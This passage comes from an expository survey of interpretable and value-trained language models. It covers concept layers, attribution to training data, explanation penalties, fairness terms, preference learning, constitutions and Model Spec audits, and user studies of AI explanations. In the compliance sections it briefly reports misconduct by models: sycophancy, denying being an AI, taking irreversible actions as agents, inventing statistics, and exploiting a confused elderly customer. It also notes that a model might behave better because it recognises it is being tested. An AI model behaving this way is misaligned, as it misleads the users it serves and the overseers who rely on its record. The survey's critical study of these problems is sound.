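Madsen and colleagues say that the base model scores within about 10% of its peers on average, which is roughly right (the peers average 57.8). The instruction-trained version scores about 26% below its peers' average. All the peers date from early 2025 or earlier, so they are a modest standard.

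LLaDA is the closest match, because it is also a diffusion model and used only about twice the compute. It leads by ten points, mostly through mathematics and general knowledge. This gap doesn't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance either, because Steerling-8B's main training text contained little mathematics or code. Madsen and colleagues also found that a schedule that masked too many tokens had eroded the model's general knowledge, which they had to restore in the second stage of training. Isolating the layer's effect at this size would require training the same model on the same data without the layer.

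### The layers that stay unread

The concept layer comes after the 32 layers that do most of the computing. It can show that "sailing" raised the score for "harbour", but not how the model inferred from the prompt that the passage was about sailing.

The concepts are also mostly topics. If the model gets a sum wrong, a high activation for "arithmetic" doesn't explain why it wrote 7 instead of 8. The explanation is probably in the earlier layers, which are as hard to interpret as those of any other transformer.

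### Similar training text is not influential training text

Steerling-8B's third kind of attribution links its output to training data. The software averages the model's internal values over a passage the model has written, and a small network converts the average into the format of a separate embedding model, which represents texts as lists of numbers. The software then looks up the most similar of the 11 billion training passages.

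The software finds training text that resembles the model's answer, but the resemblance does not show that the text influenced the answer. Suppose a thousand training pages state that Lincoln was the sixteenth president. The software may return the page with the closest wording, but deleting that page would probably not change the answer, because 999 others remain. As with the prototype model PRISM, only retraining the model without a passage would measure that passage's influence directly.

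Madsen and colleagues state this limit clearly, but Guide Labs' earlier *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) made a stronger claim, that the method traces an output to the documents that "shaped" it. In one of its examples, the model begins a proof by contradiction that the square root of 2 is irrational, and a retrieved passage explains how to disprove a claim by counterexample. The passage is related but does not contain the proof.

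Madsen and colleagues argue that a search for similar passages is meaningful when it uses the representation from which the model makes its predictions. But the stored passages are in a separate model's format, so the matches also depend on that model and on the conversion to its format.

### Training on the labels

An online forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects to training the model by rewarding it for matching concept labels. It calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the signals that people use to inspect it. Training on these signals may stop them from being an independent check. The post warns that the model could look interpretable even if the listed concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

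The additive design answers the point about causal effect because an active concept adds its contribution to the score whether or not anyone inspects it. If training had produced a model that matched the labels in one place and computed its answers in another, the named concepts' contributions would be small. The coverage measure could miss this if the model computed its answers through the discovered concepts instead, which is a good reason to report the contributions of named and discovered concepts separately.

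The objection is stronger when applied to the variables' names. Swapping the labels "sailing" and "tax law" would leave every contribution unchanged and the sum exact, so only a test of what the variables represent could reveal the mistake.

An experiment by Madsen and colleagues shows that concept names can fit badly without any sign of it in capability tests. During training, they often replace the model's predicted concepts with the true labels, so that later computation learns each concept's intended meaning. In a smaller model, they compared continuing to do this half the time with phasing it out. Both versions had the same training on labels and did equally well on capability tests. But the match between names and favoured words reached about 3.7 out of 5 when the replacement continued and stalled near 2.6 when it was phased out. Rewarding correct labels was therefore not enough to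 make the names fit. In Steerling-8B itself, the match held up after a later stage phased out the true labels.

That measure also tests only part of a name's accuracy. It checks which words a concept favours when it is active, but not when the model activates it or what other information the activation carries. The score could therefore miss leakage, in which a concept's value carries more information than its name indicates. Plant and Guo's demonstration may include an example. The chatbot described a computer scientist in male terms, and suppressing a concept called "Person-Role Nouns" made the description gender neutral. The concept may simply cover words such as "man", or it may carry information about gender that its name doesn't indicate. An auditor could check for this with the kind of leakage test that researchers ran on the bird models. Plant and Guo conclude that people can be more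 confident about using the chatbot in hiring, but neutral wording is not evidence of fair decisions.

The labels also limit the method because they describe the subject and style of text, not the model's own conduct. A false answer about gardening would get a label for gardening, since the deception label applies to text that discusses deception. Someone looking for dishonesty in the concept list could easily miss it.

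In a Guide Labs test on prompts designed to draw out harmful text, changing the model's concepts reduced the share of harmful responses from 80% to 29%. One of the methods copies the concept activations of a refusal, such as "I cannot help with that", onto the model's response. This can be useful for control, but it is weak evidence that the concepts' names are accurate, since copying the activations would work equally well if every concept had the wrong name. A full evaluation would also count how often the edited model refuses harmless requests.

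### Outside tests and other models

Steerling-8B's weights are public, so outsiders can check these results. Morishige's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes running the model on a desktop computer. This confirms that people outside the company can use it, but checking the explanations would require new concept labels and measurements of what changes when someone edits the activations.

According to Madsen and colleagues, other language models with readable layers are smaller or have shorter lists of concepts. Sun and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to choose concepts for tasks such as sorting news stories and judging whether a review is positive. With so few topics, a person could check every concept by hand, which is hardly possible with 33,732 concepts. Ismail and colleagues (2025) put a concept layer in a protein language model. The Backpack models of Hewitt and colleagues (2023) give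 each word several vectors for its different senses, but have no list of named concepts. The next-token models in the scaling experiment show that a layer like Steerling-8B's does not require a diffusion model. However, those models are not trained on masks, so they have no equally natural way to represent a missing word.

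## Ethical feedback during training

Besides labelling the concepts that a model's variables should represent, designers can train the model on judgements of right and wrong. A person may object that a model relies on the wrong evidence, makes most of its mistakes on one group, or takes harmful actions. Designers can turn any of these objections into a penalty that training reduces. The kind of objection determines what outsiders can then inspect.

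### Penalising the wrong reasons

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, describe a way for a person to mark inputs that a classifier should not use. Let Aₙd be 1 if the person marks input d in example n, and 0 otherwise. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training then minimises

L(θ) + λ · Σₙ Σd ( Aₙd · ∂sₙ/∂xₙd )²

where L is the usual loss and sₙ is the sum of the logarithms of the class probabilities for example n. The derivative measures how fast sₙ changes as input d changes, so the penalty grows when the output responds to a marked input.

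Such feedback can settle a choice that the data leave open. For example, when two inputs are always identical, linear models that give them the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2) make the same predictions. If a person marks the second input, that is equivalent to adding a penalty proportional to the square of its weight, so training settles on (2, 0).

Ross and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. Penalising sensitivity to the squares raised the test score to about 96%, which is what the same network achieves on digits without squares.

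In a smaller experiment, two rules classified the images equally well, and the network always learned the same one. Marking the pixels that this rule needs made the network learn the other. This required marking about 5% of the images, or only 50 images if every training batch included some of them.

Designers usually choose λ by checking accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, this method will favour a λ of zero. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty is about as large as the loss.

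They also suggest a procedure for when nobody knows what to mark. The software trains a model, marks the inputs it was most sensitive to, trains another model with a penalty for sensitivity to those inputs, and repeats. An expert then chooses among models that are accurate for different reasons. On the digits with grey squares, the second model already matched the accuracy of a network trained without squares, although nobody had pointed the squares out.

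The marks record in readable form what the designers ruled out, and an inspector can question them without examining the network's internals. They do not show which of the remaining inputs the model uses.

### A network that relied on the agar

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) adds a person to the training loop, an approach called explanatory interactive learning. The model predicts a label for an example and presents an explanation, such as a heat map over an image. The person corrects the label or the explanation, and the model trains again. The approach is mainly for cases where the model predicts the right label from the wrong evidence. A system that collects only labels would count these cases as successes.

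One study applied the method to a leaf disease of sugar beet. Discs cut from healthy and infected leaves lay on agar, a nutrient jelly, under a camera that records many more wavelengths than red, green and blue. A network told the two apart with 99% accuracy, which seemed too high for such a hard task. Heat maps showed that it recognised infected samples by the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots. The agar under infected leaves reflected light differently.

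A plant scientist decided that the background is never valid evidence, and the researchers penalised the network's sensitivity to everything outside the leaf.

| Test images | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced by its average colour in training | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average colour of whole training images | 50% | 82% |

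The original network did no better than guessing on one of the altered sets, so the drop from 99% to 95% is mostly the loss of a shortcut. For ordinary colour photographs, no penalty setting made the network ignore the background completely. Schramowski and colleagues think this is because three colours carry too little information about the leaf for the network to do without the agar.

The "interaction" here was one rule that the researchers applied to every image. Schramowski and colleagues also state that the method assumes the explanations are faithful and the person's corrections are right. The correction was easy to defend in the sugar beet case, but experts do not always know the right reasons, and a mistaken correction would teach the network to ignore good evidence.

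### When the explanation improves more than the model

A network can satisfy a penalty on sensitivity and still use the marked input. Suppose x is the shade of a square, always 0 or 1 in training, and the network computes

h = 10 · ReLU(x − 0.5) − 10 · ReLU(x − 0.6)

The value h is 0 for any x below 0.5 and 1 for any x above 0.6. It is flat around 0 and 1, the two shades that occur in training, so the derivative and the penalty are both zero there. But changing the shade from 0 to 1 still changes h from 0 to 1, and the rest of the network can base its answer on h.

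In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested how far penalties on explanations change what a model relies on. They pasted pictures of clothes onto photographs and added a shortcut that indicated the class: a coloured square, a typical kind of background, or a tint over the whole image. The shortcut was random in the test images.

Penalties that pushed a model's attributions onto the garment raised the share falling there by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on extra copies of the pictures with everything except the garment blanked out raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. Dembinsky and colleagues chose the strength of each method by its accuracy on the shortcut-free test, which a designer could not normally do, so even these gains are somewhat optimistic.

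They explain the gap by Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise it. The location of the attributions is a proxy for what the model uses, and training can improve the proxy without changing what the model uses. Blanking out the background changes the evidence available to the model. This worked best for squares and backgrounds and less well for the tint, which also covers the garment.

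The earlier successes are consistent with this. The squares on the digits were small and easy to mark, and Schramowski and colleagues also got good results by altering the data. On pictures of clothes with telltale patches, adding one copy of each picture with the patch randomised raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%. Adding three such copies raised it to 85%, the same as with a penalty.

Dembinsky and colleagues found no simple relation between a model's accuracy and the faithfulness of its explanations. When the background was strongly misleading, training on blanked-out copies made the model more accurate and less reliant on the background, but all six attribution methods they tried became less accurate at identifying what affected its output. A heat map that looks right after training on heat maps is therefore weak evidence of what the model relies on, so anyone who uses this kind of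 feedback should test the model on altered inputs.

In medical images, an expert's box around an abnormality usually includes some healthy tissue, so a model that had to fill the whole box would learn to spread its evidence over healthy regions. *Learning from the Right Regions* (2026) therefore proposes penalising only the share of the evidence that falls outside the box.

### Fairness terms and why they conflict

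A designer can also leave the reasons alone and judge the outcomes. Suppose the lender's model flags people who are likely to default, and call it a false alarm when it flags someone who would have repaid. To even out false alarms between groups A and B, training can minimise

L(θ) + λ · ( false alarm rate in A − false alarm rate in B )²

or minimise L on condition that the gap stays below a limit. Software usually compares the average scores of the people who repay, because the number of flags changes in jumps and gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly.

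A designer might equalise the false alarm rate, the share of defaulters the model catches, the share of flagged people who default, or the effect of group membership in a causal graph. These aims conflict when the groups have different base rates (shares of people who default).

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers | 100 | 100 |
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and would default | 40 | 16 |
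| Flagged but would repay | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flagged people who would default | 80% | 80% |
| Share of defaulters flagged | 80% | 80% |
| Share of repayers flagged | 20% | 5% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, and the model catches the same share of defaulters in each. But a reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be refused. Chouldechova (2017) showed that this follows from arithmetic. If p is the base rate, v the share of flagged people who would default, and t the share of defaulters flagged, then

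false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) · (1 − v)/v · t

If v and t are the same in both groups but p differs, the false alarm rates must also differ, unless the model never raises a false alarm or never catches a defaulter.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores. A score is calibrated if, within each group, 30% of the people with a score of 30% default, and so on for every other score. The average score in a group then equals its base rate p. Let y be the average score of defaulters and x that of repayers, and suppose that each is the same in both groups. Then

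p · y + (1 − p) · x = p

has to hold for two different values of p. The left side is a straight line in p, so it can equal p at two points only if x is 0 and y is 1. The model would have to give every defaulter a score of 100% and everyone else a score of 0%.

The dispute over COMPAS arose from a conflict between two definitions of fairness. ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were about twice as likely as White defendants to have had a high score. The company that made COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same risk in both groups. Both claims could be true because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups. Part of that difference may come from label bias, which a fairness term computed from the same label cannot correct.

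Meeting a fairness term does not guarantee that anyone is better off. The lender in the example could equalise the false alarm rates by randomly flagging another 12 reliable borrowers in group B. Both rates would then be 20%, but nobody in group A would be better off.

If a lender publishes its fairness term, applicants can see which gap it tried to close and, from the term's weight λ, how much accuracy it was willing to give up. An auditor can check the result using predictions, outcomes and group membership, without inspecting the model. This is harder for loans because nobody finds out whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The term also doesn't explain how the model reaches its scores, and a network trained with it is as hard to interpret as one trained without it.

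### Putting a price on harm

Some models act as well as predict. In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn more. A designer can subtract a penalty for harm:

total = reward − λ · harm

Suppose action A has a reward of 10 and a harm of 1, and action B has a reward of 8 and a harm of 0. If training subtracts λ from the reward for each unit of harm, the totals are 10 − λ and 8. Training favours A if λ is below 2 and B if it is above 2, and the two tie at exactly 2. Publishing λ would show people how much benefit the designer thought would offset a unit of harm.

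A large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty for harm. At a weight of 3, B beats A by 8 to 7, but an action with a reward of 12 and the same harm of 1 totals 9 and beats both. Designers who want to exclude a harm regardless of the reward have to set a limit on it and let training raise the reward only within that limit.

The weight's effect also depends on how accurately harm is measured. If a detector detects A's harm half the time, the average penalty is λ/2, and the choice flips only when λ reaches 4. If it never detects the harm, no weight can change the choice. For a language model, the detector is usually another learned model, so although λ is a simple, public number, it multiplies the output of a network that nobody can fully interpret.

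### Learning from preferences

Few people could say how many points of harm an insulting answer contains, but most can say which of two answers they prefer. Preference learning turns such choices into a reward. A second network, the reward model, gives each answer a number r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is modelled as

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp( −(r(a) − r(b)) ))

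If the reward model gives two answers equal rewards, it predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer either one. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, the chance that the rater will prefer it is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to give a high probability to the choices that raters made. The language model then learns by reinforcement to write answers with high rewards, usually with a penalty for becoming too different from the model it started as.

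A person can read any one of the comparisons, but there may be hundreds of thousands of them, and the standard they imply isn't stated anywhere in the process. Raters may reward an answer for being right, for being long, or for agreeing with them. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made it more sycophantic, contrary to the company's own published guidelines. OpenAI blamed how it had weighted its feedback signals.

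The formula also hides disagreement among raters. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer a blunt answer to a medical question and 40% always prefer a gentle one. The reward model fits this with a gap of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, between the two answers' rewards. It would fit the same gap if every rater were nearly indifferent and chose the blunt answer 60% of the time.

Training then amplifies the raters' preference. The more strongly it optimizes for reward, the closer the model comes to always giving the blunt answer, even to people who would have preferred the gentle one. If the company had hired raters from a population with the opposite split, the gap would be −0.41 and the model would learn to be gentle. The choice of raters is therefore an ethical decision, even if the company treats it as a recruitment matter. Publishing who the raters were and how they split on each comparison would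 reveal that decision, which a single reward hides.

Longer instructions can make labels more consistent. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a definition of harassment that runs to over 300 lines, so that annotators decide borderline cases by the text rather than by their own views. This replaces the judgement of many raters with that of whoever wrote the definition. It improves transparency because a critic can read the definition and object to a specific line, but the data no longer shows where raters would have disagreed.

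### Training on written principles

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which uses written principles to train a model. The model answers a prompt designed to draw out something harmful, criticises its own answer using a principle from a list, and rewrites it. The researchers train the model on the rewritten answers. Next, the model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace human comparisons about harm in training the reward model, which still uses the same logistic formula.

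Anthropic's 2023 list of principles drew on sources such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to *Anthropic Unveils New Constitution for Claude Emphasizing Understanding Over Rule Following*. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) replaced that list with a long document that explains the reasons behind the desired conduct. Its list of authors includes "several Claude models", so the judgements that shape the next model come partly from earlier ones. The document relies mostly on judgement, but Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, notes that it also contains hard constraints, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. Unlike the harm penalty, these constraints cannot be outweighed by other benefits.

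Anthropic describes bringing the constitution into Claude's training through documents that accord with it, example responses to difficult questions, and varied reinforcement learning environments. Each lowered the rate of misconduct in test scenarios that differ from Claude's training and tempt it to misbehave.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the version of 29 October 2026, which groups its guidance under faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within the limits set by both. OpenAI's judgement therefore takes precedence over that of developers and users.

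Principles are most informative where they conflict. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, so neither a model nor a reader learns what OpenAI wants in hard cases. The complaint is fair as a point about transparency, because an example in which every value supports the same answer doesn't show how much weight each value has relative to the others.

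Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other. In one, a user who is about to address a board asks for a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs. Twelve leading models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests. OpenAI's five models all broke the Model Spec of the time in 9.7% of the cases where they disagreed most with each other, compared with 0.7% of the cases where they agreed. When very different answers all break the spec, the most likely cause is the spec itself, and Zhang and colleagues did find principles in it that contradict each other.

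### How closely conduct follows the text

SpecEval tested 16 models in 2025 on prompts written for each principle. Anthropic's models complied with Anthropic's principles 82% of the time, OpenAI's models with OpenAI's principles 76%, and Google's models with Google's principles 64%, as judged by each developer's own models. Google's figure is hard to interpret because the Google document was a set of rules from 2022 for a research chatbot called Sparrow. SpecEval also deliberately included prompts likely to cause failures, so these rates don't measure compliance in ordinary use.

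A flawed principle can also cause a low score. OpenAI's text at the time required models to respond to an emergency with a disclaimer and generic advice. Judges therefore marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, even though, as Ahmed and colleagues point out, the explanation would prevent harm.

In March 2026, OpenAI published its own test, *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), with 596 prompts written with the help of AI models and covering 225 specific points. In one, a developer tells a model to reply with exactly one haiku whatever happens, and a user asks for three. Compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute figures too seriously, because the prompts are few, mostly simple, and not weighted by importance. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, was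 also the grader.

In *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, outside researchers broke Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197, then had an AI auditor try to provoke violations over long conversations. The violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. The remaining failures included models denying that they were AI while playing a role a business had given them, taking irreversible actions as agents, and inventing statistics.

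GPT-4o failed 28% of OpenAI's simple prompts but only 11.7% of the hostile tests. The definition of a violation evidently affects the failure rate more than the difficulty of the test does, so rates can only be safely compared within one study. In both studies, newer models did better than the oldest ones.

The results are worse when the person in charge asks for the forbidden act. In *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to*, the Aithos Foundation (2026) placed agents in simulated businesses whose instructions led to conduct that the model's own maker prohibits, such as exploiting an elderly customer's confusion to sell a premium package. Violations ranged from 2% of runs for Claude Opus 4.8 to 79% for Grok 4.3, and nine of 16 models broke the rules in most runs. These are raw scores from AI judges, and most of the policies are terms that bind customers, not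 principles used to train the models. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with published principles for their models' conduct, had the lowest rates. That fits the idea that training on principles works, though these companies differ from the others in many other ways.

AI judges produce most of these figures, and they disagree about as much as human raters do. Zhang and colleagues gave three models the full Model Spec and asked whether responses complied. Each pair of models agreed about 70% of the time, and agreement was 0.42 on a standard scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges often interpreted the same wording differently. The 9.7% figure for requests on which all five OpenAI models failed is based on majority votes, and it rises to 49.4% if one judge's objection is enough. Counting single objections will always give a higher figure, but a fivefold difference means that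 the result depends mostly on the voting rule.

Guo and Wolfe also reduce several scores to a single result. Their grader rates each response five times from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counts as a pass. Ratings of 7, 7, 6, 2 and 1 therefore pass, just as five 6s would. Guo and Wolfe repeated one grader to reduce noise, but if the ratings came from five people, the same method would count a response as compliant even when two of them seriously objected.

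### Why published principles do not explain the model

Outsiders can use a published principle to learn what a developer intended and as a standard for complaints. The audits suggest that it also increasingly helps them predict what a model will do, but reading it does not reveal how the model computes its answers. Suppose two models both refuse to help write a fraudulent letter to pensioners. One represents the harm to the letter's reader, while the other has learned that requests containing the word "pensioner" are risky. Both comply with the principle, and a test that uses the word "pensioner" cannot distinguish them, but the second model will help a fraudster who writes "retired customers" instead.

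The best reply is that people rarely need to know more than how someone or something behaves. We rely on professional codes, track records and penalties to trust doctors and loan officers, without inspecting their neurons. A regulator who wants to know whether a model will deceive customers may reasonably care more about the 2% than about the circuit behind it. A principle that comes with reasons might also generalise better than a list of cases, as Anthropic hopes its new constitution will. Some developers also train models to refer to the principles in their written reasoning, which seems to show how the principles are applied.

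Much of this is right. For everyday uses that resemble the tests, a good record is more useful than a partial account of the network, and it is available now. But the comparison with professionals depends on knowing how conduct in one setting carries over to another, and we have far more experience of that with people than with models. Training that targets a model's visible reasoning can also make that reasoning less informative. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* acknowledges that outsiders cannot tell whether the improvement came from training on the principles, better training in general, or models recognising that they were being tested. In the last case, the record would be a poor guide to conduct outside tests.

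GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes evidence from a model's behaviour from evidence about the developer's processes, and finds significant gaps in both. Developers could fill one of these gaps by training two otherwise identical copies of a model, one with the principles and one without, and publishing how differently they behave. This would show whether training on the principles changes behaviour. To find out whether the trained model refuses a request because the request is harmful or because it contains a particular word, someone would still have to change the wording, or the model's internal activations, and check whether the model still refuses.

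## Whether transparent models help the people who use them

Making a model readable may not help people use it better, so researchers test this with users. Their studies measure four outcomes. Simulation is how well people predict the model's output on a new case. Error detection is how well they notice wrong outputs. Decision quality is how good their own final decisions are with the model's help. Trust is how much confidence they report in the model, which may differ from how often they follow it.

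People who can predict a model's output may still fail to notice when it is wrong. Someone who knows that a pricing model adds $350,000 for every bathroom can work out its price for any flat, but may not ask whether a third bathroom is worth that much in a one-bedroom flat.

Following a model more often doesn't necessarily improve decisions either. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right in a share p of cases. A person agrees with a share c of its right answers and a share w of its wrong ones. Then

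person's accuracy = p · c + (1 − p) · (1 − w)

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and is right 80% of the time. If a person agrees with it in 90% of the cases where it is right and 60% of the cases where it is wrong, the person is also right 80% of the time. A convincing explanation might raise those agreement rates to 95% and 80%. The person would then agree with the model in 92% of all cases instead of 84%, but would still be right 80% of the time.

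### Predicting a model but missing its mistakes

The bathroom example comes from *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), which reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. For nearly every flat, all four versions made the same prediction, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

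The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom worked without a model. Those who saw the two-input model with its weights were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary flats, they followed it no more closely than others followed the eight-input model whose workings were hidden. Following their model more closely would have helped them, because it was more accurate than they were.

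The last flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, gave the same result.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers on the screen distracted people from how unusual the flat was. They also suggest that people who had correctly worked out the model's high price then anchored on it. If so, being good at simulating the model made them worse at detecting its errors. The participants were laypeople using one simple model with little at stake, so the result may not apply to professionals, but it does refute the assumption that visible weights always help people catch mistakes.

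### Concept bottlenecks as decision support

A concept bottleneck model might avoid this problem, because it gives people a few named findings to check instead of a set of weights. Earlier tests of concept correction mostly simulated an expert who always knew the true values. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested the design on 705 people in two studies.

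In one study, 363 people judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The model's six concepts included "time pressure" and "reply request". In the other, 342 people sorted photographs into two species of sparrow, using concepts such as "striped chest" and "white throat". Each person classified ten items and got no feedback. The model was right about eight of the ten.

Bogani and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of four conditions. The table shows how often they chose the right class.

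| Help from the model | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted class only | 81% | 79% |
| Class and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Class and concepts that people could edit | 83% | 83% |

With the emails, people did better with each of the three kinds of help than with no help, and the three did not differ significantly from each other. With the birds, people did better than with no help when they had either version with concepts, but not when they had the class alone. Neither version with concepts was significantly better than the class alone, however, so the main comparison gives no clear evidence that concepts improve decisions. Someone who accepted every prediction would have scored 80%.

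The results for error detection are also mixed. When the model misjudged an email, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the class. The advantage did not recur with the birds, where the published averages imply roughly 50% with fixed concepts and 55% with the class alone.

People edited wrong concepts more often than correct ones, changing 33% of the wrong bird concepts and 5% of the correct ones (22% and 9% for emails). Editing was associated with better answers for birds but not for emails. On birds, people were right 88% of the time when they edited the concepts and 79% when they didn't. About a third of the people who could edit never did. Excluding them raised bird accuracy in the editing condition to 86%, a barely significant improvement over showing the class alone.

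That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because it excludes the less engaged people from only one group. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains everything, since the same exclusion made no difference with emails. Their reply is reasonable but not decisive, because effort may help more in an unfamiliar task where it is useful to look closely at the picture.

They conclude that concept bottlenecks help when people find the task hard, the concepts are easy to recognise, and people interact with the model. The two studies cannot separate the first two conditions, because the bird task was less familiar and also had clearer concepts. The bird task was also a favourable test, because the researchers chose photographs in which every concept was visible and checked the labels by hand, which avoided the labelling faults that Saralajew and colleagues found in the same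 collection.

Trust did not rise with transparency. Overall ratings did not differ between the three kinds of help. Compared with people who saw only the class, those who edited concepts were less inclined to agree that the model could outperform a novice. They may have seen it get concepts wrong, in which case their lower trust was sensible.

### Trials with doctors and in a parole task

Professionals know more about their cases, so they may get more out of an explanation. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images of melanomas and harmless moles. They first saw the images with only the AI's diagnosis. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images and diagnoses again, with the visual characteristics that supported each diagnosis marked on the picture. Accuracy, averaged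 over the two classes, rose from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

The gain is less than half an image per doctor. Everyone saw the explanations second, so practice with the task or the images may account for some of it. The network also produced the diagnosis and the characteristics through separate outputs, so it was not a strict bottleneck. The explanations may therefore have helped by reminding doctors what to look for, rather than by accurately describing how the network decided.

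In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Those who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those working alone and 7.2 points more often than those who saw a plain diagnosis. Better advice may explain part of this improvement, because GPT-4 itself was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. An analysis that adjusted for this difference still favoured the reasoning, but there was no significant benefit in the cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong.

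*Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) reports that 16 clinicians became significantly more confident with an interpretable tool, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. The paper presents it as an advantage that clinicians could separate their confidence from the model's accuracy. This seems more like a risk, because a doctor who is more confident but no more accurate has less reason to seek a second opinion.

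*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies involving clinicians. In several studies, explanations based on concepts or examples were associated with both better clinician opinions of the system and better results on objective measures. Attributions, such as heat maps, more often improved only clinicians' opinions. The reviewers call this evidence methodologically fragile.

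In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) gave 48 laypeople a parole task with profiles based on the COMPAS data. Displays of the AI's supposed ethnic bias made their decisions less biased than when they worked alone, though only marginally fairer than AI recommendations without the displays. The researchers had produced the bias figures with a random number generator, so people can evidently respond well to a warning that doesn't describe a real model.

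### Why explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive

People often defer to a computer even when it gives no reason for its advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build credibility. Inexperienced radiologists were accurate 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

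An explanation can lead people to follow a wrong prediction because it usually supports the model's answer, whether or not that answer is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict students' results or adults' incomes with the help of GPT-4o. People followed the model's predictions more often when these came with a neutrally worded explanation, but they were no more accurate. In an exploratory analysis, much of the increase came from following wrong predictions.

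The format of a model's answer also matters. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, radiologists who saw a list of five possible diagnoses gave that wrong answer 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was correct. The figures were 25% and 31% with a single diagnosis, and 30% with step-by-step reasoning. In theory, a list of alternatives should encourage doubt. However, these figures come from only four to seven wrong diagnoses per format, and GPT-4 was not wrong on the same cases in every format.

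Explanations do not always lead to overreliance. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews and found that all three kinds of explanation improved people's decisions. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* reports cases in which a person and the AI were both wrong at first, and reading the AI's explanation led the person to the right answer. An explanation can help in this way if it contains something the reader can check against the case.

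### Changes that reduced overreliance

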